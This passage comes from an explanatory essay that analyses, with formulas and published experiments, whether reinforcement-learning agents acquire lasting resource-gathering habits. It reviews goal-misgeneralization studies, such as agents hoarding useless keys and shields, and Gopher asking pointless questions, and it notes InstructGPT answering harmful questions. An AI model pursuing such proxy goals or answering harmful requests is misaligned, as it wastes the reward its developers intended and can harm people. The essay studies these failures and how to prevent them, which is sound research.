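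The habit that grew stronger there was "try the key again", which isn't resource-gathering, and the models learned it before reward training began. But its growth closely matches the two-weight model. Near the boundary, runs were also almost all-or-nothing, learning to switch either on all nine test rules or on none. In one run, the preference for switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where the model had never tried the hammer during training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues haven't looked inside the models, but they suggest that all the rules share one mechanism, so a success on any rule strengthens it for the rest. In the two-weight model, a single v would then serve many kinds of exception. Their frequencies would add up, and an exception too rare to learn by itself could be learned along with the others.

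### How long the habit spreads before it retreats

How long does the agent's tendency to gather in exceptions keep growing? The answer depends mainly on one ratio,

r = pL / ((1 − p)G),

the pressure against gathering in exceptions relative to the pressure for it everywhere else. Let x be the distance that v has fallen below zero, so the logit in exceptions is w − x.

1. Dividing the rate of change of w by that of x gives dw/dx = σ'(w) / (r · σ'(w − x)) − 1.
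2. For large logits σ'(w) is close to e^(−w), so σ'(w)/σ'(w − x) is close to e^(−x), and dw/dx ≈ e^(−x)/r − 1.
3. Integrating from w = x = 0 gives w ≈ (1 − e^(−x))/r − x.
4. The logit in exceptions stops rising when w and x grow at the same rate. Then dw/dx = 1, so e^(−x) = 2r and x = ln(1/(2r)).
5. Putting this into step 3 gives the turning point, w ≈ 1/r − 2 − ln(1/(2r)).

Step 2 is wrong while w is small, but x is tiny then and the error hardly accumulates as long as r is small. At p = 10% the formula gives a turning point of 5.5, and solving the equations numerically gives 5.9.

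Speed falls roughly as e^(−w), so the time needed to reach the turning point grows exponentially in 1/r. Under the same approximations, that time is about 0.41 · r · e^(1/r) / ((1 − p)G) unit steps. The table uses G = L = 1, with numerical corrections where they matter.

| Share of episodes that are exceptions | Separate weights: steps until the agent gathers in only 5% of exceptions | Shared weight: value of w at the turning point | Shared weight: steps until gathering in exceptions starts to fall |
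|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 5.9 | about 630 |
| 5% | 520 | about 15 | 4 to 5 million |
| 1% | 2,600 | about 93 | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

When exceptions make up 10% of episodes, the agent's rate of gathering in them rises from 50% to a peak of nearly 99%, then takes roughly another 950 steps to return to 50%. When they make up 20%, the rate starts to fall after only about 25 steps. It falls from the first step if r is above one half, which for equal stakes means that exceptions are more than a third of all episodes.

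*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) reports a result that fits with unlearning being slower than learning. In a single state with two actions, training first pushes the policy towards one action and then rewards the other. Under fairly mild conditions, undoing n policy-gradient steps takes at least n further steps.

The robot's case is less extreme than the bottom row. Stopping gains 4 points on long errands and loses 1 on short ones, so if a fifth of errands are short, r is 1/16. With a shared weight, the robot would need roughly 80,000 unit steps before it began to unlearn its wasted stops, whereas with separate weights it would be nearly rid of them after about 130. A small loss delays the correction just as a low frequency does, because the model depends only on their product, pL. Training methods that normalise advantages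 weaken this link.

### Slow learning without any sharing

Mei and colleagues show that softmax policy gradient can be very slow even when each state has its own logits. In their example, three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts by taking them with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. Their bound on the remaining shortfall after t iterations is 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If that probability dips to 1 in 150, as in the model, 1/c² is 22,500.

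Mei and Osband explain why the policy gets stuck. When one action has nearly all the probability, the agent rarely takes the best action, so the best action's logit grows slowly. Meanwhile, actions worse than the favourite pull the average reward down, which gives the favourite a positive advantage, and its logit grows at almost full speed. This trap needs at least three actions, so it can't occur in the two-weight model. It would add to the delay for a real robot that can stop, drive off or hesitate at the door.

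A policy that starts out certain and wrong may not recover in any practical time. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports bandit tests (single decisions with no later consequences) in which only one of three actions gave a reward and the policy began almost fully committed to a wrong one. The policy did not improve during the test with the ordinary gradient estimators, or even with the exact average gradient, although all of these methods did well when the policy started undecided.

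*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the most pessimistic result. It constructs an environment with at most three actions per state in which the number of iterations needed grows doubly exponentially in the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The policy starts with equal probability on every action, training visits every starting state equally often, and every gradient is exact, so neither rare contexts nor a bad start explains the delay. The delay builds up along a chain of states, because the time each state needs is at least roughly the time needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. This mechanism differs from the shared weight, and it would matter for exceptions where gathering reduces reward many steps later. In the two-weight model's exceptions, gathering reduces reward immediately.

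### Interference between contexts

The closest published model to the two-weight model is in *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), which solves it exactly. It has two contexts and two actions, and a different action is rewarded in each context. Each context has its own weight, and both share a *bias*, a weight that acts in every context. The paper measures interference as the cosine of the angle between the two contexts' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The cosine is −1/2 throughout training in the paper's example and about −0.71 in the two-weight model, because common contexts in the two-weight model have only the shared weight.

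Interference like this creates regions where improving in one context stalls or reverses progress in the other. An agent that starts training near zero performance in both contexts is more likely than not to start in such a region. It then learns one context, gets stuck on a plateau, and only later learns the other. In tests with eight conflicting contexts, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

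The plateaus require both interference and an agent whose current behaviour determines what it learns from. Schaul and colleagues removed each condition in turn. The plateaus disappeared when they used separate networks, or a table in place of the shared bias. They also disappeared when the agent acted at random during training, or learned from correct answers instead of rewards, though the interference was as strong as before. A standing drive that persists after it stops being useful would be a plateau of this kind, in which the agent has learned the long errands but not yet the short ones.

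*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a large network, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The study compared training on hard mathematics problems, which the model almost never solved at first, with training on the same problems mixed with easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but that progress soon levelled off below what training on hard problems alone achieved. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem stopped learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem did less harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise finds that problems a model can already solve receive most of the learning signal, leaving less for those it is weaker on.

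With hard problems, as with exceptions, the right behaviour almost never occurs, so reward can't strengthen it. But hard problems aren't exceptions in the sense used here, because the easy problems don't reward a habit that fails on the hard ones.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested whether interference explains why some problems stay unsolved, and found little interference. Gradients from correct and incorrect attempts were about as similar on problems the model failed to learn as on those it learned. According to *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), reinforcement learning causes much less conflict between tasks than training on example answers does, because advantages, and therefore updates, shrink as the model masters a task. This shrinkage does not necessarily help the model learn exceptions. In the two-weight model, updates from common contexts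 fade as w grows, but so do updates from exceptions, because the agent has stopped trying other actions in those contexts.

The angle between gradients may be a poor guide to whether training on one task will harm another. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained language models on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. The gradients of different domains were nearly unrelated over the whole network, but later training still damaged particular earlier skills. They trace the damage to small sets of changes in computations that the reasoning domains share. A short return to mathematics training at the end raised the model's mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04, so much of the loss was easy to repair. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures interference between individual prompts, counting two as interfering if an update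 that improves one tends to lower the chance of success on the other. The useful comparison for resource-gathering would be between tasks where gathering increases reward and tasks where it doesn't, but none of these works makes it.

### What changes the result

The huge numbers in the table come from a particular arrangement, in which exceptions use the default plus a correction and common contexts have no weight of their own. If common contexts also get their own weight, as in the example that Schaul and colleagues solve, half of what the agent learns there goes into a weight that doesn't affect exceptions. At p = 1%, gathering in exceptions then peaks at about 95% and starts to fall after about 580 unit steps, instead of 4 × 10⁴⁰. Because the agent never becomes as certain to gather in exceptions, it keeps trying the alternative often enough to learn from it.

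The strength of the cue's input to the network also matters. If the input is three times as large, each change in v has nine times the effect on the logit, and the turn comes after roughly 20,000 steps. If the input is −1 in common contexts and +1 in exceptions, the interference disappears and learning is at least as quick as with separate weights. So a robot that already computes the length of its route has a large head start. For policies built on fixed features, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) finds that a key condition for reaching the optimum is whether the features can reproduce the order of the rewards, rather than their exact values.

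A real network has many weights, some shared and some specific, and its features change as it learns. In the model, training can learn the exception within a few hundred steps or never learn it, and we can't tell from the model where a given network would fall between these extremes.

Developers can also keep the agent from becoming certain. An *entropy bonus* rewards unpredictable behaviour, with a strength usually written τ. Mei and colleagues show that the best policy is then the softmax of the rewards divided by τ, which in the two-weight model means a logit of G/τ in common contexts and −L/τ in exceptions. Neither depends on how rare the exceptions are. With τ = 0.2 and G = L = 1, w can't rise much above 5, and at p = 1% it takes the agent several thousand unit steps to learn not to gather in exceptions. However, the agent will always make the wrong choice about 1 time in 150 in both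 kinds of context. Mei and colleagues prove that learning with the bonus also converges much faster, at a rate of e^(−Ct) for some constant C, though C can be small. The *log barrier* is a harsher penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability nears zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses it to maintain exploration, and the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives a bound on the number of iterations that grows only polynomially.

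This is harder in large models. When Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus, the language model's output became more and more random early in training and never recovered, and the model solved no more of the hard problems than before. An entropy bonus spreads probability over everything the model might do, and very little of that is useful for a language model. The robot has only two actions, so it quickly finds the right one by acting at random. Qu and colleagues succeeded by showing the model the opening of a correct solution, so that it solved the problem at least sometimes and training had successes to reinforce.

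Occasionally forcing the agent to act at random has a similar effect, provided the learning rule treats those actions as the agent's own choices. Suppose it does, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, and a tenth of actions are random. At p = 1%, learning in exceptions then never slows below a minimum speed, however strong the habit becomes, and gathering there falls back to 50% after roughly 10,000 unit steps. But if the rule uses the standard correction, which reweights random actions because the agent wouldn't have chosen them, the average update and the delay are the same as without random actions.

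The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how fast v changes. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's step by the typical size (the root mean square) of its recent gradients. If v receives a gradient in only 1% of updates, its average gradient is proportional to 1%, but the typical size is proportional to the square root of 1%, which is 10%. At the start, v would therefore move about a tenth as fast as w instead of 1/98 as fast. In the key-and-hammer puzzles, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that plain gradient descent needed two to three times as many successful groups of attempts as their usual optimiser, a variant of Adam.

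*Natural policy gradient* goes further by measuring the size of each step by the change in the agent's behaviour rather than in its weights. In the two-weight model, this cancels the effects of both the rarity of exceptions and the agent's certainty, so the logit in exceptions falls by L per unit step from the start. Li and colleagues note that it also avoids their exponential delay, and suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO and TRPO, two widely used methods that build on it. But it can only use what the agent has sampled. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that a method learning from sampled actions is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if it doesn't commit too quickly to an inferior action. For example, a robot that learns quickly from its first few lucky stops may never sample the alternative.

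Mei and Osband propose a more targeted change that puts more emphasis on actions that are both surprising and better than average, and less on surprising actions that turn out badly. They tested it on a network that labels handwritten digits and shares all its weights across images. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for anything from 1 to 10,000 steps, and then trained it by reward for 10,000 steps. Ordinary policy gradient, even with the Adam optimizer, ended with more errors when the first stage was longer, while the new method did equally well regardless of that stage's length.

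In their own counterexample, one weight sets an action's probability in two states, and the action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other. An idealised version of the method ignores the bad outcomes and settles on taking the action about 9% of the time, which is worse than never taking it. They write that it is an open question whether the method can deal with conflicting states that the agent rarely visits.

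## What do agents learn when the exceptions are missing from training?

In the two-weight model, the correction v changes only during exceptions. If training contains none, p is 0 and v never changes, while the shared weight w keeps rising. The agent will then gather in any exceptions it meets after training exactly as often as it does elsewhere. The reply to the argument for a drive doesn't apply to this agent, because training never penalised it for gathering. Real networks are less predictable than the model, and finding out how they respond to new combinations of inputs requires training some and testing them.

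Researchers study this question under the name *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward there, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the rewarded one. That other goal is a *proxy*, something that correlated with reward in training but later does not.

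### Spare keys

Langosco and colleagues tested gathering with a game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. Any key it touches goes into its inventory. If it reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The heuristic is "pick up keys", and the exception is a maze where the agent already holds enough keys for the remaining chests. The agent played from the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps without meeting that exception.

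In the test mazes, the agent opened some chests as it went, but it routinely collected all the keys before going for the remaining chests. This delay lowers its discounted return, though usually only slightly. With the discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour takes about 5% off the value of a chest opened afterwards. Occasionally the agent lost much more because it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, shown in the inventory at the top right of the screen, while there were still chests to open.

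That second failure suggests that the network had learned to head for anything that looks like a key, with little regard to what the key was for. An agent planning to stockpile keys would have no reason to head for a picture of one it already owned. In training, chests were plentiful and the agent presumably used most keys soon after finding them, so it would seldom have seen a full inventory.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to seek keys because collecting them is a denser signal than opening chests, meaning that it happens more often while still going along with reward. This explanation is limited, because an agent that clears a training maze picks up exactly as many keys as it opens chests. Collecting keys can be more frequent only when the agent finds a key and then fails to reach a chest, which should happen mainly early in training. They also point out that with chests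 all over the maze, an agent can concentrate on looking for keys, which are scarcer, and still score well. This seems to me a stronger point than density.

The published evidence is a description of the behaviour and a plot of average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, with no count of wasted keys. Langosco and colleagues didn't try adding spare keys to some of the training mazes, although they found in another game, CoinRun, that a small share of exceptions helped a great deal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did reproduce the basic result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built their own version of keys and chests and again found misgeneralization when exceptions were missing or rare.

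### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares agents that encountered the exception in training with agents that didn't. Its Monster Gridworld is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple earns the agent 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point whenever one catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. The agent can carry up to ten shields but never gets a reward for picking one up.

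Shields are useful only while there are monsters, so the best policy is to focus on shields at first and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. There are almost always monsters during the first 25 steps, but a trained agent has often destroyed them all later on, so only the longer training episodes gave agents much experience of a grid without monsters. For each training length, the researchers trained ten agents, excluded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

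The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and they collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random, as one would expect if they just walked over some on the way to apples.

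This is a cleaner test than the one with keys and chests, because the agents differed only in the length of their training episodes. They all saw the whole grid, including whether it had any monsters, so the 25-step agents could see the exception. Shorter episodes also leave less time for a shield to be useful, but that should make shields less attractive, and the agents trained on short episodes were the ones that collected too many.

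Shah and colleagues also point out that the 25-step agents had some of the relevant information, since they received points for eating apples and never for a shield. A person might infer from this that shields are only a means to an end. Policy-gradient training doesn't supply that inference, and the agents hardly ever encountered a grid without monsters.

The 25-step agents did adjust to the absence of monsters, but not enough. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum from "always prefer shields" to "prefer shields only when there are monsters", and place these agents "in the middle of the spectrum". On their video page, *Goal Misgeneralization*, they write that the 25-step agent "doesn't switch completely" to apples, whereas the 100-step agent switches almost entirely.

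The two-weight model predicts no adjustment. The difference may be because the number of monsters fell during training, even in short episodes. In a sample episode from the paper, one of the five monsters is gone by step 13. A shield is worth less when there are fewer monsters, so the network may have learned to collect fewer shields as their number fell, and partly kept this habit on a grid with no monsters. If so, an agent can learn part of an exception from milder versions of it. The published results don't show whether this explanation is right.

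### How much the researchers had to tune

These results show that an agent can keep a habit after it stops being useful, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, many of their examples were designed to produce misgeneralization. In an exchange in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the results had taken. Rohin Shah described the work from memory, warning that some details were probably wrong.

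For Monster Gridworld, the team knew from the start which mechanism they wanted to show, and they adjusted the set-up quite a bit before the results were fairly clean. At one stage the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignore the shields, so they made the monsters faster. At another it moved almost at random, perhaps because there were so many apples and shields that planning a route made little difference. When they tried a version in which training never ended, the agent typically failed to learn to collect shields. Several other ideas never worked well enough to publish. For instance, they had guessed that a language model accustomed to summarising news might invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour looked more like general confusion than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

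In two of the paper's examples, the behavior arose without anyone trying to produce it, but neither involves gathering resources. In one, an agent that had learned by following an expert kept following a partner that led it the wrong way. In the other, InstructGPT answered harmful questions in detail.

The comparison between 25-step and 100-step agents is still valid despite this kind of tuning, since both played the tuned game. But the tuning does mean that a habit like this forms only if the tool is hard to do without and the agent becomes competent at getting it. The delivery robot's spare battery might be hard to do without if nearly every errand were long, but not if the robot could usually manage by driving more slowly.

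### Gathering information that the model already has

A language model can learn a similar habit from examples, without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Every expression had two unknown variables, so the computer always asked the user for two values before answering. The prompt began with the instruction that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values.

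Gopher then received new expressions with zero to three unknowns. It generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a pointless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied that it was 6, Gopher answered 8.

Gopher learned most of a conditional skill from the samples, as it adjusted the number of questions to the number of unknowns, but it asked at least one question even when nothing was unknown. Shah and colleagues describe the misplaced goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. None of the ten samples contradicted this goal, although the written instructions did. Shah recalled that the test came from the idea that a model might come to treat information-gathering as valuable for its own sake, and that the test worked straight away.

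Gopher's weights didn't change during the test, so the result isn't direct evidence about credit assignment. But it shows that a missing exception can cause problems even when a model learns without weight updates. Gopher is also an old model, and it didn't receive the reinforcement training that later models do.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report an experiment closer to the keys-and-chests one with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model read a text map of a small grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

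The pull toward the key was weak. About 97% of the model's moves in those grids were optimal. Only around 2% wrongly headed for the key, and some of those would have done so by chance. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, while a model with no preference would do so in about half. Taking the path with the key isn't an exception in itself, because both paths are the same length, but the model reached the goal slightly less often in those grids than in matching grids with no key (71% against 76%).

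Thorstad doubts that a language model would hoard keys, since it can explain why hoarding is a mistake. These results partly support him. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in words before each move, and it ignored the useless key most of the time, but it still sometimes went for the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. They didn't control the model's training, so it isn't known whether it had seen many useless keys or none.

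### Exceptions that arrive late

Keeping an agent in training indefinitely might look like a way round the problem, since it would eventually meet every exception that matters. Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld shows what can happen in the meantime. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees. With n trees standing, and n below ten, the chance that a new one appears is

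max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

This comes to about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop freely when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are few. The agent learns continuously in 256 copies of the grid, which never reset.

At first the agent moves at random and seldom chops anything, so the grids stay nearly full. While they do, getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Reward climbs to a peak, and then the agent strips most of the grids bare and gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns not to chop indiscriminately when only one to three trees are left, and both the trees and its reward recover. By the end of training, it tends to chop no more than a random agent when there are six trees or fewer, and it chops readily when there are seven or more.

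Chopping trees in this game differs from fetching batteries because chopping is itself rewarded and the agent stores nothing for later. But the agent still ended up with a rule that depends on the number of trees, as the reply predicts once exceptions arise. It learned the rule late because the exception didn't exist until the agent was skilled enough to cause it. It could learn the rule only because trees occasionally grew back on bare ground. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

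Further training may also fail to supply the exception. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent to find a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores.

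Features that the first stage had rewarded kept some of their attraction after the second, even when the second goal lacked them. In these runs the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so a leftover preference for the old one had cost the agent nothing. Brown and Young's mathematical model of the process makes this explicit. It represents the agent's preferences by a short list of numbers w, which move in proportion to

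(1 − τv) · σ'(v) · Sᵀφ.

Here φ lists the features of the rewarded object, v is the value the agent currently gives that object, and τ is the strength of an entropy bonus. S is a table of how readily training on one feature changes the value of each feature. The factor σ'(v) is the slope of the sigmoid, as in the two-weight model, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. Every update points in the direction Sᵀφ, so training on a new object lowers the value of an old feature only if S links that feature to the new object.

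Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, although the large number of object pairs partly makes up for that. Their agents learned to seek objects that earned reward directly. No one has yet tested whether a preference for useful but unrewarded things, such as shields, would last as well through a second stage.

### A habit or a goal?

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, treats studies of goal misgeneralization as the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence" and includes keys and chests among its examples. This claims more than the experiments support. Langosco and colleagues write that their work doesn't demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a network learns to run its own search for ways to achieve some objective. Shah and colleagues say a model has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task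 well, even if the model doesn't represent the goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares how well we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it maximises some reward or that it reacts by a fixed rule, like a thermostat. They applied the test in a simple gridworld but not in keys and chests, where they hypothesise that the agent's objective is to "collect as many keys as possible". They accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour equally well. A rule such as "move towards the nearest thing that looks like a key" would explain most of it, including the trips to the inventory display.

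How badly the agents did is also in some doubt. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but never define what counts as low reward. For keys and chests, they compare reward in the test mazes with reward in the different mazes used for training. Regret in the test mazes would be a better measure. The paper treats Monster Gridworld as a partial exception, and the agents trained on 200 steps do provide a reference point there.

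A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists several goals that would have worked about equally well for the 25-step agents in training. They could have learned to collect shields and apples, to collect shields only while there are monsters, or to collect exactly five shields and then apples. The post suggests that training tends to find the simplest of these, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so more weight settings produce it. That would favour "shields and apples", but the 25-step agents collected fewer shields than this goal implies. A commenter proposed looking instead at the order in which a network learns things. That fits the two-weight model, which learns the general habit first and any correction later, although neither idea predicts how far towards apples an agent would switch.

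A standing drive is defined by behaviour alone. The agents that collected too many keys or shields come close to meeting that definition, since they gathered even when it reduced their reward. But gathering had rarely reduced reward during training, and in Monster Gridworld, agents that had spent time without monsters did not gather too much. The experiments include no example of an agent that kept gathering after training had repeatedly penalised it for doing so.

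Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish an agent's goals, and they also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B. They could recover a rough map of the grid from the network's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, as well as some of the moves it was about to make. But these grids had no keys, so the results don't show whether the model represents a useless key as something to reach.

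## How common must the exceptions be?

Agents that saw no exceptions in training kept collecting keys and shields they had no use for. Adding a few exceptions can prevent this kind of mistake, but the share needed varies widely. In one experiment, one training example in a thousand was enough, while in another a network ignored exceptions that made up a large part of its training data.

### A coin and a piece of cheese

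CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Like picking up keys, going right had served the agents well throughout training, though it isn't a way of gathering resources.

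The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. When that share was just 2%, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and larger shares helped more. The usual training set was 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would hit an invisible one. Even the agents that had met no exceptions reached the coin slightly more often than this. They weren't completely indifferent to it, which may partly explain why so few exceptions were enough. An agent that ran past a misplaced coin also lost its whole reward for the level.

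In a second experiment, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region in each training run. The mice improved as the region grew, but they still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

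Exceptions were common in those mazes. If the region is a square of 4 × 4 cells, for example, the cheese lies outside the exact corner in 15 levels out of 16. But a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese and loses only a few steps, and it never encounters cheese on the far side of the maze during training. So a habit can survive common exceptions if they are all similar and the habit does little harm in each.

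### How a proxy can count as near-optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse the effect of rarity mathematically. They compare the true goal, which the reward measures, with a proxy. A *level* is one training environment, such as a particular maze. In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there gives no reason to abandon the proxy. In a *distinguishing level*, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible reward by more than some amount C. If a robot's proxy goal is to collect batteries as well as deliver parcels, a short errand is a distinguishing level.

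Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β their share among the levels the agent meets afterwards. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at one whose average reward is within ε of the best. Rewards are scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1.

The first theorem covers ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within the slack pursues the proxy optimally and loses more than βC on average after training. The proof goes as follows:

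1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and falls more than C short of the best reward in each distinguishing one.
2. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition.
3. In distinguishing levels it can't lose more than 1, because that is the highest possible reward.
4. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α × 1, which is no more than ε.

Suppose that 1% of training levels and 90% of later levels are distinguishing, and that C is 0.5. Such a policy loses at most 0.01 per level on average in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

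Step 3 allows for the largest possible loss. The actual average loss may be much smaller, because it is the frequency of the exceptions times the average loss in them. If we divide the delivery robot's points by 10, a robot that always stops for a battery loses 0.1 on each short errand. If a fraction α of errands are short, its average loss is 0.1α. With a slack of 0.01, it counts as near-optimal as long as no more than 10% of errands are short, although the theorem guarantees this only up to 1%.

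The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not that it will. Policies that pursue the true goal also lie within the slack, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the tendencies of networks and training methods that would favour one policy over another. Developers also don't choose ε directly, since it is whatever shortfall remains when training stops.

### Training against the worst case

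Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*, based on a decision rule Leonard Savage published in 1951. Training still rewards the true goal, but a second procedure, the *adversary*, chooses the mix of levels on which the agent's regret is largest. If the agent pursues the proxy, its regret comes from the distinguishing levels, so the adversary fills training with those levels, however rare they were originally.

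Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret earns within ε of the best reward on every mix of levels. This bound doesn't depend on the share α. A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and therefore on every other mix. Conversely, any policy that earns within ε of the best reward on every mix is within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret.

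This guarantee requires the distinguishing levels to be available for training, though nobody needs to know in advance which ones they are. It also requires the reward to be right in those levels, which is a strong assumption for unusual situations that developers may not have thought about. The adversary also has to find the worst mix, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it misses.

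Finally, the agent must be able to tell levels apart. Suppose the robot's delivery slip is blank, and it stops for a battery with probability q. On the original scale of points, its regret is q on short errands and 4(1 − q) on long ones. Its worst-case regret is lowest when q is 0.8, so a minimax robot stops on four errands in five, however rare short errands are. If it later runs only long errands, it loses an average of 0.8 points per errand compared with a robot that always stops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a weaker version of the theorem for such cases, with an extra term for this loss.

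The adversary must look for high regret rather than low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues built one that looked for low reward, it found mazes that no agent could solve. In one game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of those from the usual generator. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary mazes.

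### Three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary training on three games that take place in mazes of 13 × 13 squares:

| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is somewhere else | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
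| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and scored the agents only on distinguishing levels. Scores fell when the share was below those in the table. The agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, so they hadn't failed to learn the game. In distinguishing levels, they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or they carried more keys than they needed.

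The keys-and-chests result goes further than the original experiment, because these agents had met spare keys in training. They trained for 400 million steps, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so an agent with spare keys in 1% of its training mazes played at least 31,000 episodes in such mazes. It still gave keys too much priority even after this much experience of exceptions, which is closer to a standing drive than anything in the earlier experiments.

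However, the habit may not have reduced reward much in that experience. A detour for a spare key usually reduces reward only slightly, and picking up a key on the shortest route doesn't reduce it at all. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these mazes only approximately distinguishing. They report average scores and average numbers of keys held, which don't show how much reward an agent lost for each unnecessary key.

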